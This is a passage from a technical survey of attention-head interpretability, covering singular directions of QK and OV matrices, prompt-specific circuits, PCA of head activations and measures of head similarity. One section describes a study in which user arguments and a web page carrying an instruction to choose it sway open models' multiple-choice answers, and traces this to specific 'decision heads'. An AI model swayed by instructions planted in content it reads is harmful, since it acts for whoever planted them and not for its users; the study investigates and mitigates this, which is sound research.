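Knowing the active directions also helps trace where a head gets its information. Nearly every earlier head writes something that a later head can read, so a search through complete vectors turns up far too many connections. Franco and Crovella kept only the part of each earlier write that lay along the active directions. Head 8.6 then stood out as a source for two heads that copy names to the output, which agreed with earlier research on this task. The heads in the most frequent connections only partly matched the previously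 identified circuit, with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69.

They then subtracted these small pieces from the residual stream. With some exceptions, removing a connection weakened the model's preference for the right name, and adding an extra copy strengthened it. The changed vectors generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the originals, so very small changes to the stream measurably affected the answer.

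### When singular directions match features

A short list of active directions is more useful if each one corresponds to a feature, which is a property the model represents as a vector, such as "this token is a name". There is no obvious reason to expect this, because singular directions are perpendicular to one another by construction, while a model may have far more features than dimensions, in which case its features can't all be perpendicular.

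*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studied this in a toy model whose features could be observed directly. Each token was a sum of features, and the model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and recover them. Without an attention head, the features formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

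They then added a head and trained it to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The trained QK matrix had a single large strength, whose $u$ direction aligned with the first feature and whose $v$ direction aligned with the second. The two chosen features became perpendicular to all the others, which reduces interference when the model recovers them. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, every chosen feature aligned with a singular direction.

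They also proved a result for one pair of features, $x$ on the query side and $y$ on the key side. If the head should attend only when both are present, then training gives a rank-1 matrix with

$$u\propto\Sigma_X^{-1}x,\qquad v\propto\Sigma_Y^{-1}y,$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the features on each side are spread through the space. If they are spread evenly in all directions, these matrices are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. If the features crowd into some directions, the singular directions tilt away from them. In a further experiment, the researchers made the toy features about as unevenly spread as features appear to be in GPT-2. The mean cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75.

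Nobody can look up the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If singular directions match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should explain why a head prefers one token to the others. They subtracted the average score of the competing tokens from the score of the attended token, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. They then found the smallest number of terms that add up to at least this difference. The 2024 rule gives the same number when applied to the same terms, because the remaining terms must sum to zero or less.

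In Pythia-160M, the heads known to matter for IOI typically needed only one to four directions by the end of training, fewer than at the start. Most of the heads tested in GPT-2 also needed few directions. In a control on Pythia, randomly rotating the singular directions while keeping their strengths the same removed the sparsity, so a few large strengths can't explain it. Some of the biggest contributions came from directions with the smallest strengths.

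This is good evidence that the directions are special, but it only indirectly supports the claim that they are features. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some might instead match directions common to many features. The theory is also less informative about heads that respond to more features than they have dimensions. When this happened in the toy model, some features had to share directions, although most singular directions still aligned with a feature.

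### Circuits for single prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide that a model solves the same task in different ways. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. The researchers project what each earlier component wrote onto each singular direction of a later head, and call each piece a candidate signal. They rank the signals by estimated effect on the attention weight and remove them one at a time, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. They add the removed signals to the circuit as connections, then repeat the procedure for the earlier heads.

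This method requires only one run of the model. For models with rotary position embeddings, it rotates the token vectors before applying the QK matrix, so each head still has a single matrix to decompose.

Most of the signals they found use one singular direction. Comparing the circuits for different prompts showed that a head can keep its role while receiving different information. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits fall into two groups, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second in the opening clause. Head 9.9 copies that name in both groups. When the name comes second, several earlier heads mark it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depend more on the exact wording than on the order of the names.

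The same pattern appears across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. It uses many of the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals partly differ by language.

The verbal descriptions deserve some caution because language models both wrote them and judged how well they fit. By that test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. The decline with model size is a concern for using the method on much larger models.

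### Several functions in one name-mover head

Heads such as 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small are called name movers because they attend to an earlier name and copy it to the output. Ahmad and colleagues asked whether such a head really has just one function. They gave every singular direction in the model a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which scales its contribution. For the OV matrices and MLP layers, activations from a corrupted version of the prompt fill the part that the mask removes. With the model's weights frozen, they trained the masks to minimise

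$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_m\big)+\lambda\sum_k m_k.$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions, and the second penalises every direction kept.

For IOI, the masks kept about 9% of the directions. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70, and the masked model made the same prediction as the original on 77% of prompts. For the pronoun task, keeping about 3% of the directions gave 86% agreement. On a third task, where the model must complete a year later than a given one, agreement was 33%. That task has many right answers, so the masked model may perform better than this figure suggests, even though it often chooses a different answer from the original. The learned selection still reproduced the model's predictions better than keeping the strongest directions or a random set.

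Within the QK matrix of head 9.6, three of the selected directions behave quite differently:

| Direction | Mask value | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.53 | The first token of the text, with values 20 to 25 times larger than for later tokens |
| 7th | 0.64 | People's names positively (mean +3.52) and actions such as "went" and "gave" negatively (mean −4.44) |
| 28th | 0.97 | Names, especially at first mention ("Kevin" gets 5.22 at first and 2.07 when repeated) |

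The seventh direction separates people from actions, and the 28th favours names that are new to the text. Both could plausibly help the head find the right name. The first direction looks more like an attention sink. These labels come from patterns in example prompts, and Ahmad and colleagues say they have not yet established the causal role of each direction. Perpendicular directions also need not have independent functions, because the three terms add up inside one softmax and the head still produces only one set of attention weights for each query token.

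### Swapping the "he" and "she" directions

Ahmad and colleagues ran a more direct test on the pronoun task. They took the OV directions associated with gender and, on each prompt, replaced each direction's reading with its average for the opposite gender. They added the resulting change to the residual stream just before the unembedding, and also tried scaling it up.

| Size of change | "He" predictions flipped to "she" | "She" predictions flipped to "he" |
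|---|---|---|
| 1× | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2× | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5× | 100% | 100% |

The unmultiplied swap is the most informative row because it uses readings that the model produces on real prompts. These directions seem to supply much of the evidence for "he" but less of the evidence for "she". The swap shrank the average logit lead of "she" over "he" from 2.84 to 1.01 but did not reverse it. The rest must come from other directions or from other parts of the model, such as the MLP layers.

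Complete reversal in both directions takes amplification, which makes it weaker evidence about how the model normally works. At 20 times the normal size, the average lead of "he" on masculine prompts goes from 2.53 to −42.31, far outside the usual range. The change also goes straight to the output, and the write directions were already known to favour gendered pronouns. A large enough push along them would be expected to change the prediction even if the model rarely used them. (A later section takes up the use of such directions for steering.)

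### Filter heads in Llama-70B

The query token enters the score formula only through the numbers $x_i\cdot u_k$. Copying a head's query vector from one prompt into another replaces all of these numbers at once and leaves the keys unchanged. Researchers can therefore use this copying to test what the query side of the QK matrix carries without first identifying individual singular directions.

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, used this test on Llama-70B. They gave the model a list of items and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. Some heads in the middle layers attended from the end of the prompt to the fruit. They saved these heads' query vectors and copied them into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model usually named that fruit.

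Because changing one head often had little effect on the answer, Sen Sharma and colleagues trained a mask to select a group of heads, which came to 79, less than 2% of the total. Their causality score, the share of cases in which the model picks the item that fits the transplanted request, was 0.863 for types of object. The same heads scored 0.836 for people's professions and 0.504 for nationality, but only 0.041 for words that rhyme. The heads seem to handle many requests based on meaning, with each request encoded in the query. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model select items of either type, with a score of 0.65.

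The match depends on the keys too. When the researchers also swapped the keys of two items, the model chose the wrong item, as predicted, in 78% of cases. The heads were necessary for the task. Blocking them cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while blocking the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%.

However, the scores fell to nearly zero when the question came before the list. In that case, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result at that item's position. The heads still encode some of the request, but the answer depends mostly on the stored results. A head's weights are the same in both cases, so examining them can't show which method the model will use.

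### Pooling the weights of all heads

SVD of one head's weights finds the directions that are important for that head. Finding directions that many heads use requires combining the weights of those heads. One approach, reader-writer PCA, looks for the residual stream directions that heads most share when they read and write.

The starting point is a measure of how well one component can read what another writes. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calls it the coupling coefficient. For a write matrix $W$ and a read matrix $R$,

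$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coefficient is high when the strongest write directions point the same way as the strongest read directions. If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average exactly $1/d_{\text{model}}$. (A later section covers scores for comparing the weights of two particular heads.)

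A simple version of pooling shows where PCA comes in. Suppose $R$ reads only one direction, a unit vector $d$. Its squared coupling to a head with write matrix $W_h$ is then $d^{\top}W_hW_h^{\top}d\,/\,\lVert W_h\rVert_F^2$. Averaging over all heads gives

$$d^{\top}\Big(\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{W_hW_h^{\top}}{\lVert W_h\rVert_F^2}\Big)d,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. The direction with the highest average is the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets. This is the same calculation as PCA without centring, except that the matrix comes from weights instead of activations. The read matrices can be pooled in the same way.

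Wang pooled the coupling coefficients of all heads in a model and found a two-dimensional subspace that is critical for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. Deleting these two dimensions removed 82–96% of induction in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. PCA of activations and searches for outlier dimensions pick out different subspaces, so the weights contained information that those methods missed.

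It is striking that deleting only two dimensions, from a stream of 768 or more, causes the loss of induction. This shows that induction depends on the deleted subspace. But the deletion affects every component that uses those dimensions, so further tests would be needed to show that the subspace serves induction in particular. Coupling coefficients measure only which connections the weights permit, not how much a model uses them on real text.

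### Heads that share some directions and not others

The singular directions of GPT-2 small suggest that two heads can share one function but differ in others, whereas whole-head comparisons treat them as either redundant or not. Besides head 9.6, Ahmad and colleagues examined heads 9.9 and 10.0. All three have directions that respond to the first token of the text, but the other directions in 9.9 and 10.0 differ. One in head 9.9 gives repeated names an average score 2.31 lower than first mentions, while one in head 10.0 scores names and places higher than verbs and function words.

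Franco and colleagues' study of alignment cites earlier evidence that certain singular vectors are nearly the same in several heads, although similar functions do not guarantee identical vectors.

Heads that share only some directions can look more or less redundant than they are. Two heads that share a very strong first-token direction may look like duplicates even if only one of them helps to find the right name. Other heads may look unrelated overall but share the one weak direction that matters for a task. If a researcher deletes one of them, the other might make up for the shared direction, but everything else the deleted head did is lost.

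## Using PCA and SVD to find structure in recorded activations

Decomposing a head's recorded activations, rather than its weights, gives the directions along which the activations vary over a chosen set of prompts, and how much they vary along each. The calculation is quick, but deciding how many components are meaningful and finding out what they represent takes longer.

### From a matrix to a tested component

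SVD of a centred matrix with one row per prompt gives each component a direction, a score for every prompt and a singular value $\sigma_k$. The entries of the direction, called loadings, show how much each column contributes, and the score shows how far a prompt lies along the direction. The component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

These shares, listed in order, form the spectrum. A sharp drop after the third share suggests that three patterns stand out from the rest. Many spectra fall gradually, though, so it helps to have a rule for how many patterns to keep.

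One way to choose the number of components $k$ is to test reconstruction on held-out prompts. The researcher finds the components on some of the prompts and checks how well the first $k$ rebuild the rows for the others. An extra component can never make this fit worse, so the test is whether it improves the fit by more than a random direction would. A stricter version hides part of each held-out row, estimates the scores from the visible part and predicts the hidden part. With too many components, these predictions usually get worse because the estimated scores start to fit noise.

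Another rule compares the components with a null made by shuffling each column separately, which keeps the column's variance but removes its relationship to the other columns. The researcher repeats the decomposition on many shuffled copies and keeps the leading components that explain more variance than the same-ranked component in, say, 95% of the copies.

In GPT-2 small, a head's writes can vary in at most 64 dimensions. Shuffling each of their 768 columns independently removes that limit, so with enough prompts even an untrained head would probably appear more structured than the shuffled null. Shuffling the 64 coordinates recorded before $W_O$ gives a fairer comparison.

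To interpret a component, researchers read the prompts that score highest and lowest on it. If the prompts at one end all mention dates and those at the other end don't, the component may track dates. Researchers can test this guess with new prompts that differ only in whether they mention dates. Finally, they intervene by changing the head's output along the component, then separately changing the rest of the output, and compare how the two changes affect the model's answer.

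### One head, one layer or a table of effects

Components computed from a single head's output are specific to that head, so the first component of one head has no particular relation to the first component of another.

Concatenating the outputs of a layer's heads in GPT-2 small gives a matrix with 12 blocks of 64 columns, one block per head. The squared loadings of a principal component add up to one, so their sum within a block is that head's share of the component. If a component is spread over five heads, their outputs change together but may still carry different information. Heads with large outputs also tend to dominate the components.

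Variance in recorded outputs doesn't necessarily relate to the model's behaviour, so a researcher has to establish that connection separately. This step isn't needed for a table of scalar effects, where each entry already measures a change in the model's answer.

### Working through the four-head table

The invented table from the section on recording activations is an example of this last kind. Its columns are already centred, and the squared entries for heads A, B, C and D add up to 20, 80, 4 and 20, for a total of 124. Head B's column is exactly twice head A's, so the two form a single pattern with a sum of squares of 100. C and D are uncorrelated with this pattern and with each other, so each forms a separate component.

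| Component | Singular value | Share of variance | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.6% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 16.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The first component loads on A and B in the ratio 1:2. Its scores are 6.71, 2.24, −2.24 and −6.71, so the prompts to read are p1 and p4. For the second component, they are p2 and p3. The effective rank is

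$$\gamma=\frac{124^2}{100^2+20^2+4^2}\approx1.48.$$

Scaling every head to unit variance makes A and B identical columns, so they load equally on the first component, which now explains 50% of the variance. C and D explain 25% each, so the choice of axes in the plane they span is arbitrary. The effective rank rises to $4^2/(2^2+1^2+1^2)\approx2.67$.

In the unscaled version, one pattern accounts for most of the variation in the heads' effects on the answer, so the effective rank is close to 1. The scaled version shows how many different patterns there are, regardless of their size. There are three, and the effective rank is a little below 3 because two heads share one of them.

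The zero in the last row would appear for any four heads, because there are only four prompts. The large first component is also weaker evidence of structure than it looks. If we shuffle each column separately, A lines up perfectly with B, in the same or the opposite order, in 1 of 12 shuffles. D has the same chance of lining up with B, because it contains the same four numbers as A. At least one of them does so in about 16% of shuffles, and the first component is then at least as large as the real one. It is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, even though A and B match exactly.

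### Finding the heads through which persuasion works

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, used PCA on heads that they had already found by intervention. They asked four open models (4 to 12 billion parameters) factual questions with four possible answers. Before listing the options, the user argued for one of the wrong ones by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. In the clean version of each prompt, the user expressed no preference. When a model had answered the clean version correctly, the argument led to a wrong answer in 34% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

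For the patching experiments, they kept cases where the model switched to the wrong answer the user had argued for. They also required the chosen option to lead the others by at least 10 percentage points in both the clean and persuasive versions. For Llama 3 8B, this left 277 prompt pairs. They then ran the persuasive prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the clean run, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer rose.

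Patching most heads had little effect. In Llama 3 8B, patching head 17.24 (head 24 of layer 17) raised the probability by 47 points, while patching the next best head raised it by 12. Sun and colleagues call heads with such a large effect decision heads. They selected one in each of Llama, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 7B, and two in Qwen3 4B. The effect was less concentrated in Qwen, where a third head, which they did not select, raised the probability by 22 points.

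They also tested a search task in which the model picks the best of four web pages, one of which contains an instruction to choose it. The same heads had large effects on this task, although another head had a slightly larger effect in Gemma.

### Three components for four options

Sun and colleagues then ran a separate PCA on each decision head's output, combining clean and persuasive prompts, including cases where the model resisted. In Llama's head 17.24, the first three components explained 38%, 27% and 20% of the variance on the factual questions, and the fourth explained 2%. Across all five heads and both tasks, the first three together explained 70% to 91%.

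These components encode which option the model chooses. The outputs form four clusters, one for each letter from A to D, near the corners of a tetrahedron. The output stays at the corner for the correct answer if the user's argument fails, and jumps to the corner for the option the user argued for if it succeeds. Requiring a 10-point lead may make these jumps look sharper than they usually are, since it excludes cases where the model is nearly undecided.

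The number three comes largely from the task having four options. Four points can differ from their average in at most three independent directions, so any head that writes one of four distinct vectors will produce up to three large components. With ten options, there could be up to nine. The spectrum of head 17.24 has an effective rank of about 3.9 because many small components add to the total but little to the sum of squares.

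Even a clear tetrahedron could be a by-product that the rest of the model doesn't use. To test this, Sun and colleagues patched only the part of each head's output within the three components, then only the part outside them. The table shows the change in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points, for the factual questions.

| Head | Variance in the three components | Whole output patched | Three components patched | Everything else patched |
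|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 17.24 | 84.5% | +47.4 | +50.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 29.11 | 79.7% | +65.9 | +80.0 | −0.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 18.19 | 69.6% | +36.4 | +33.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, 24.29 | 80.6% | +28.0 | +29.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, 24.31 | 71.9% | +36.0 | +37.5 | 0.0 |

This is strong evidence that the model uses the three components. In OLMo's head, the other directions hold 30% of the variance, but patching them restored only one point. Patching both Qwen heads at once restored 80 points, compared with 64 for the sum of their separate effects, so testing the heads one at a time understates their combined effect.

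### How the argument reaches the decision heads

A decision head could compute the answer itself or copy it from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues projected the head's OV matrix onto the three components, giving a rank-3 matrix, and used SVD to find the three directions the head reads. The tokens of the four options already formed separate clusters along these directions before the head read them. The head therefore seems to copy the identity of whichever option it attends to.

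If so, an argument only needs to change where the head attends. In Llama, copying only the clean attention weights into the persuasive run raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points, compared with 47 points for copying the whole output. In the other models, copying the weights alone produced roughly 70% to 87% of the full effect, so changes in what the heads read probably also matter.

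They next looked for a single direction in the option tokens that controls this attention. Increasing it at one option by eight standard deviations made Llama choose that option 56% of the time, compared with 25% if the change had no effect. Random directions left the rate at about 25%. An increase this large is well outside the normal range, so the result is better evidence that the direction can control the choice than of how much it usually does. By patching earlier layers, they traced changes along this direction back to heads that attend to keywords in the user's argument.

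They also trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points on new questions and left at least 95% of clean decisions unchanged. The same training on random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. On the search task, the correction made the models less likely to choose the planted page, but it preserved only 68% to 82% of their decisions when no page contained an instruction. All these experiments use multiple choice, so the same heads may not matter when a model writes its answer freely.

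### Router heads and reports of internal changes

Some of the decision heads don't seem to be specialised for persuasion. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found them in a task that involves no persuasion. They showed a model ten labelled words and, in some runs, added a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at one of the words, leaving the text unchanged. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none".

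Averaged over six labelling schemes, the three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of altered runs, compared with 10% by guessing. The researchers had selected the concepts for these figures because the models located them well. With random vectors of the same size, the models answered correctly less than 7% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, Zou and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from an unaltered run. In each model, accuracy dropped most when they replaced the output of one or two heads in a single layer. They call these router heads. In the first three principal components of the residual stream, the ten positions largely overlapped one layer before the router heads and formed separate clusters at the router heads' layer.

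They then ran a separate PCA on every head in that layer (32 heads each in Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 16 in Gemma 3 12B). Only the router heads' outputs separated by position, while the other heads' outputs formed a single mixed cloud.

The plots probably make the contrast look cleaner than it is. Each point is an average over 30 prompts, and the plots include only points for which the model usually answered correctly. This filter favours the router heads, because they help determine the answer. Ten clusters can also span up to nine dimensions, so another head might separate the positions in components that a three-dimensional plot leaves out.

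An intervention supports the interpretation, though less strongly in Gemma. The researchers altered one position but forced the router heads to attend to the token just after a different position. The model then named this second position in 63% of runs in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 36% in Gemma. Gemma still named the altered position in 28% of runs.

The two studies found overlapping heads in all three models. In Qwen, the router heads are 24.29 and 24.31, which are also the decision heads. In Gemma, the router heads are 29.1 and 29.11, and 29.11 is also the decision head. In Llama, both studies found head 17.24, although one used Llama 3 and the other Llama 3.1. These heads most likely select one item from a labelled list, whatever the reason for selecting it. If so, persuasion is one of many things that can change the selection. The two papers share several authors and methods, so a replication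 by another team would be useful.

### What a count of components can hide

A tetrahedron also appeared in Chinchilla, a much older 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied SVD to the centred queries and keys of heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Three components explained about 65% to 80% of the variance, and the keys for A, B, C and D formed the tetrahedron. Replacing the full queries and keys with their three-component versions did not reduce performance.

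This description only partly held when the labels changed. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the three components recovered between a third and a half of the loss. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the components partly represent an item's place in a list and partly the letters A to D themselves. Testing only the usual labels could easily have led someone to think the components represent list position in general.

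Three components can also describe one continuous quantity. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a text of known length remains. They showed the model random strings of equal length, and varied that length from 5 to 49 characters. In the first three principal components, the keys lay along a curve ordered by the length of the earlier strings, and the queries lay along a similar curve ordered by position in the current string.

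The two curves are aligned so that, for two of the three heads, the query and key match best when the current position is about equal to the target length. Looking for a separate meaning in each of the three components would be a mistake, because a single number determines where a point lies on the curve. Colouring the points by a known quantity such as length makes this kind of structure easy to see, while someone who read only the prompts with extreme scores would probably miss it.

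### Variance is not function

PCA ranks directions by their variance, but a direction's effect also depends on how strongly later parts of the model weight it. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 10 and a later layer multiplies it by 0.1, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and the layer multiplies it by 3. The first component has 100 times the variance of the second but a third of the effect.

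Zou and colleagues measured something similar in another group of heads, called gate heads, that influence whether the model reports a change. They applied SVD to the changes that an added concept caused in these heads' keys. The main change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for concepts the models located well than for those they located badly. The query's projection onto that change distinguished the two groups of concepts better, differing by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80.

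They also decomposed the changes that altered values caused in the gate heads' outputs. Removing the five largest parts from each head reduced reports of a position almost as much as removing all of these changes. Removing all the smaller parts instead lowered accuracy by at most four points, even though they made up a substantial share of the output. The intervention was needed to show that the largest parts mattered in this case.

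The strongest reason for caution comes from an audit in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* of heads selected because zeroing them damaged particular tasks. The audit tested whether the structure that SVD finds in these heads aligns with labels such as the type of calculation requested. The alignment exceeded the 95th percentile of a null distribution built by shuffling the labels in 441 of 468 tests, compared with about 23 expected by chance.

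Random heads from the same layers separated the types of prompt at least as well as the selected heads, and their variance was at least as concentrated in a few directions. The shuffled null shows that the labels are related to a head's activations, but this is true of heads in general. One likely reason is that questions about dates and arithmetic contain different words, so almost any head will respond to them differently. Some of the strongest directions in the selected heads tracked surface features of this kind.

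The persuasion and introspection studies are less vulnerable to this objection. Zou and colleagues kept the text identical and compared every head in the layer. Sun and colleagues ran the same PCA on 16 other heads per model, taken from different depths, and found much weaker clustering by option. Both teams also selected their heads by patching before they looked at the components, which matters because a search through hundreds of heads for the most striking plot would probably have found one by chance.

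Comparing a head with random heads from its own layer needs no new runs if the trace already includes those heads, so there is little reason to skip it. A component that passes this check may still fail on new kinds of prompt, carry no information that works elsewhere, or be a poor direction for steering. Later sections cover these problems.

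## Measuring how similarly two heads behave

Two heads can be similar in how much they affect the answer, where they attend, what vectors they compute, or which directions their weights read from and write to. They can look nearly identical in one of these ways and unrelated in another. Every similarity measure also ignores some differences by design, and several give high scores to pure noise when there are too few prompts.

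### Correlating effects on the answer

The simplest comparison uses a table of scalar effects. In the invented four-head table, heads A and B have a Pearson correlation of 1, and every other pair has a correlation of 0. For A and D, for example, the numerator is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) + (−1) × 3 + (−3) × (−1) = 0.

Head B's effects vary twice as much as head A's, but their correlation is still 1 because the formula divides by the spread of each series. The formula also subtracts each head's average. A head that barely matters to the model's performance can therefore correlate perfectly with one that is essential to it.

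A correlation of 0 doesn't show that two heads are unrelated, either. If $a$ is head A's effect on a prompt, head C's effect on that prompt is exactly $(a^2-5)/4$. C helps most where A's effect is far from its average in either direction, and Pearson correlation misses this because it detects only straight-line relationships. (Four prompts are too few to take the curve seriously, but the same thing can happen with a thousand.)

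Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula. With no tied values, this simplifies to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_t$ is the difference between the two ranks on prompt $t$. It detects any relationship in which one series rises steadily with the other, and a single huge value can't dominate it. However, it ignores the size of the differences, so it gives the order of many tiny effects as much weight as the order of a few large ones.

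Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ widely on the same data. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) estimated the effect of patching each of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, first by patching it and then with a faster gradient-based approximation. The two sets of estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. The two sets still shared 19 of their top 20 heads. The correlations probably differ because both methods find the few heads with large effects, while the order of the thousands of heads with effects near zero is mostly noise.

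Unrelated heads can also correlate by chance. For two unrelated series of $n$ independent values, $r$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for four prompts and 0.10 for a hundred. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so with a hundred prompts the largest correlation among unrelated heads would be nearly 0.4. Searching all pairs for the highest value therefore requires more prompts or a higher threshold.

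Even in a large sample, two heads' effects can correlate because of a common cause. If every head matters more on long prompts, most pairs will correlate even if the heads do unrelated work. One remedy is to predict each head's effects from prompt length and correlate the residuals.

### Comparing attention maps

Attention weights show whether two heads attend to the same tokens. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the two heads' attention maps for a text of $n$ tokens. Cosine similarity treats each map as one long vector:

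$$\cos(A,A')=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}A'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}'^{\,2}}}.$$

Another measure uses total variation distance, a standard way of comparing probability distributions:

$$S(A,A')=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_j\left|A_{ij}-A'_{ij}\right|.$$

$S$ is easier to interpret because it equals the share of attention that the two heads place on the same tokens. Neither measure reflects what the heads write.

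Attention sinks inflate both measures. The two heads in the earlier example, which agree only about the first token, have an $S$ of 0.90 and a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In models that read from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the map is the same for every head, which also inflates both measures. Suppose a text has two tokens, and from the second token one head attends to the first while the other attends to the second. The heads differ as much as possible, but both measures give 0.5.

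Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, used $S$ to compare heads in different layers of BERT and of a vision transformer. They averaged $S$ over 10,000 inputs, then found each head's best match in another layer. Adjacent layers were the most alike. In a 24-layer BERT, the best-matched head in a layer typically had an $S$ of about 0.8 with its match in the previous layer, while the worst-matched head had an $S$ below 0.5.

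They also checked whether the architecture alone produces this similarity. They proved that for two heads with random, independent weights, the expected squared difference between the attention scores is twice the expected square of either score, as for any two unrelated quantities with a mean of zero. A 6-layer model trained on random tokens also had less similar heads than one trained on Wikipedia, whichever kind of text they tested the models on. The similarity therefore seems to come from training on natural language.

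### Heads in retrained copies of a model

The same measures can compare heads across separately trained models. Bali and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of 24 small architectures, and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 small, changing only the random seed. For each head in one copy, they compared attention maps on 100 prompts to find the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. They call the average similarity of these best matches the head's stability.

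In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. Heads within a layer also differ most in the middle layers. The two findings are partly connected, because a distinctive head has only one plausible counterpart in another copy of the model, while almost any head in a layer with many similar heads will have a good match.

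Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to tokens interacting in more varied ways in longer prompts. The identical first row probably also contributes, because it is a fifth of the rows in a 5-token prompt but only a fiftieth in a 50-token prompt.

The training method affects stability too. Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights tend to be less stable. In two-layer models this correlation is necessarily −1 or +1, because a straight line passes through any two points. Given the overall pattern, they thought limiting the growth of the weights might help, so they repeated the training with AdamW, an optimiser that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. This made the heads of deeper models more stable with almost no change in how well the models predict text.

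### Predicting one head's vectors from another's

To compare vectors, one option is to test how well a linear map can turn one head's vectors into another's. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two heads' centred vectors, with one row per token. If $C$ is the matrix that gives the smallest squared error, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\lVert Y-XC\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}.$$

Rotating or stretching the vectors in $X$ does not change $R^2$, because $C$ can undo either operation. $R^2$ does depend on which head is the target. A head that varies in 64 directions can perfectly predict one that varies in only one of them, but the second head can predict only a small part of the first head's variation.

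*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* applied this to queries, keys and values in Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2 7B, using about 30,000 tokens of web text per model. It fitted a regression for every pair of heads in which the reference head was in the same layer as the target or an earlier one. For each target, it then combined the references with the highest individual $R^2$ in one regression.

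For keys in Llama, three reference heads gave a mean $R^2$ of 0.71, close to the 0.76 for five. On a set of school maths problems, the median $R^2$ with five references was about 0.85. The figures for single pairs are less consistent. The study reports a median of 0.57 in one place and about 0.50 in another, while averages grouped by distance between layers are below 0.30. It doesn't describe testing the regressions on held-out tokens, so the values may be slightly too high.

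Before training, the mean $R^2$ for single pairs was below 0.05. The study explains this with a theorem that if two heads have random weights and their inputs vary equally in all directions, the best linear map from one to the other almost certainly leaves a large error. The calculation behind the theorem gives an expected $R^2$ of $d_{\text{head}}/d_{\text{model}}$, which for Llama is 128/4,096, or about 0.03. With five reference heads it is about 0.16, so the value of 0.76 should be compared with 0.16 rather than 0.

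The study also followed OLMo-2 from early in training to about 4 trillion tokens. At first, nearly every head's best predictor was in a different layer, as one would expect by chance, since most of the candidates are in other layers. After 50,000 to 100,000 training steps, most of the best predictors were in the same layer. To see whether the weights were becoming aligned, the study calculated how many dimensions the heads in a layer share:

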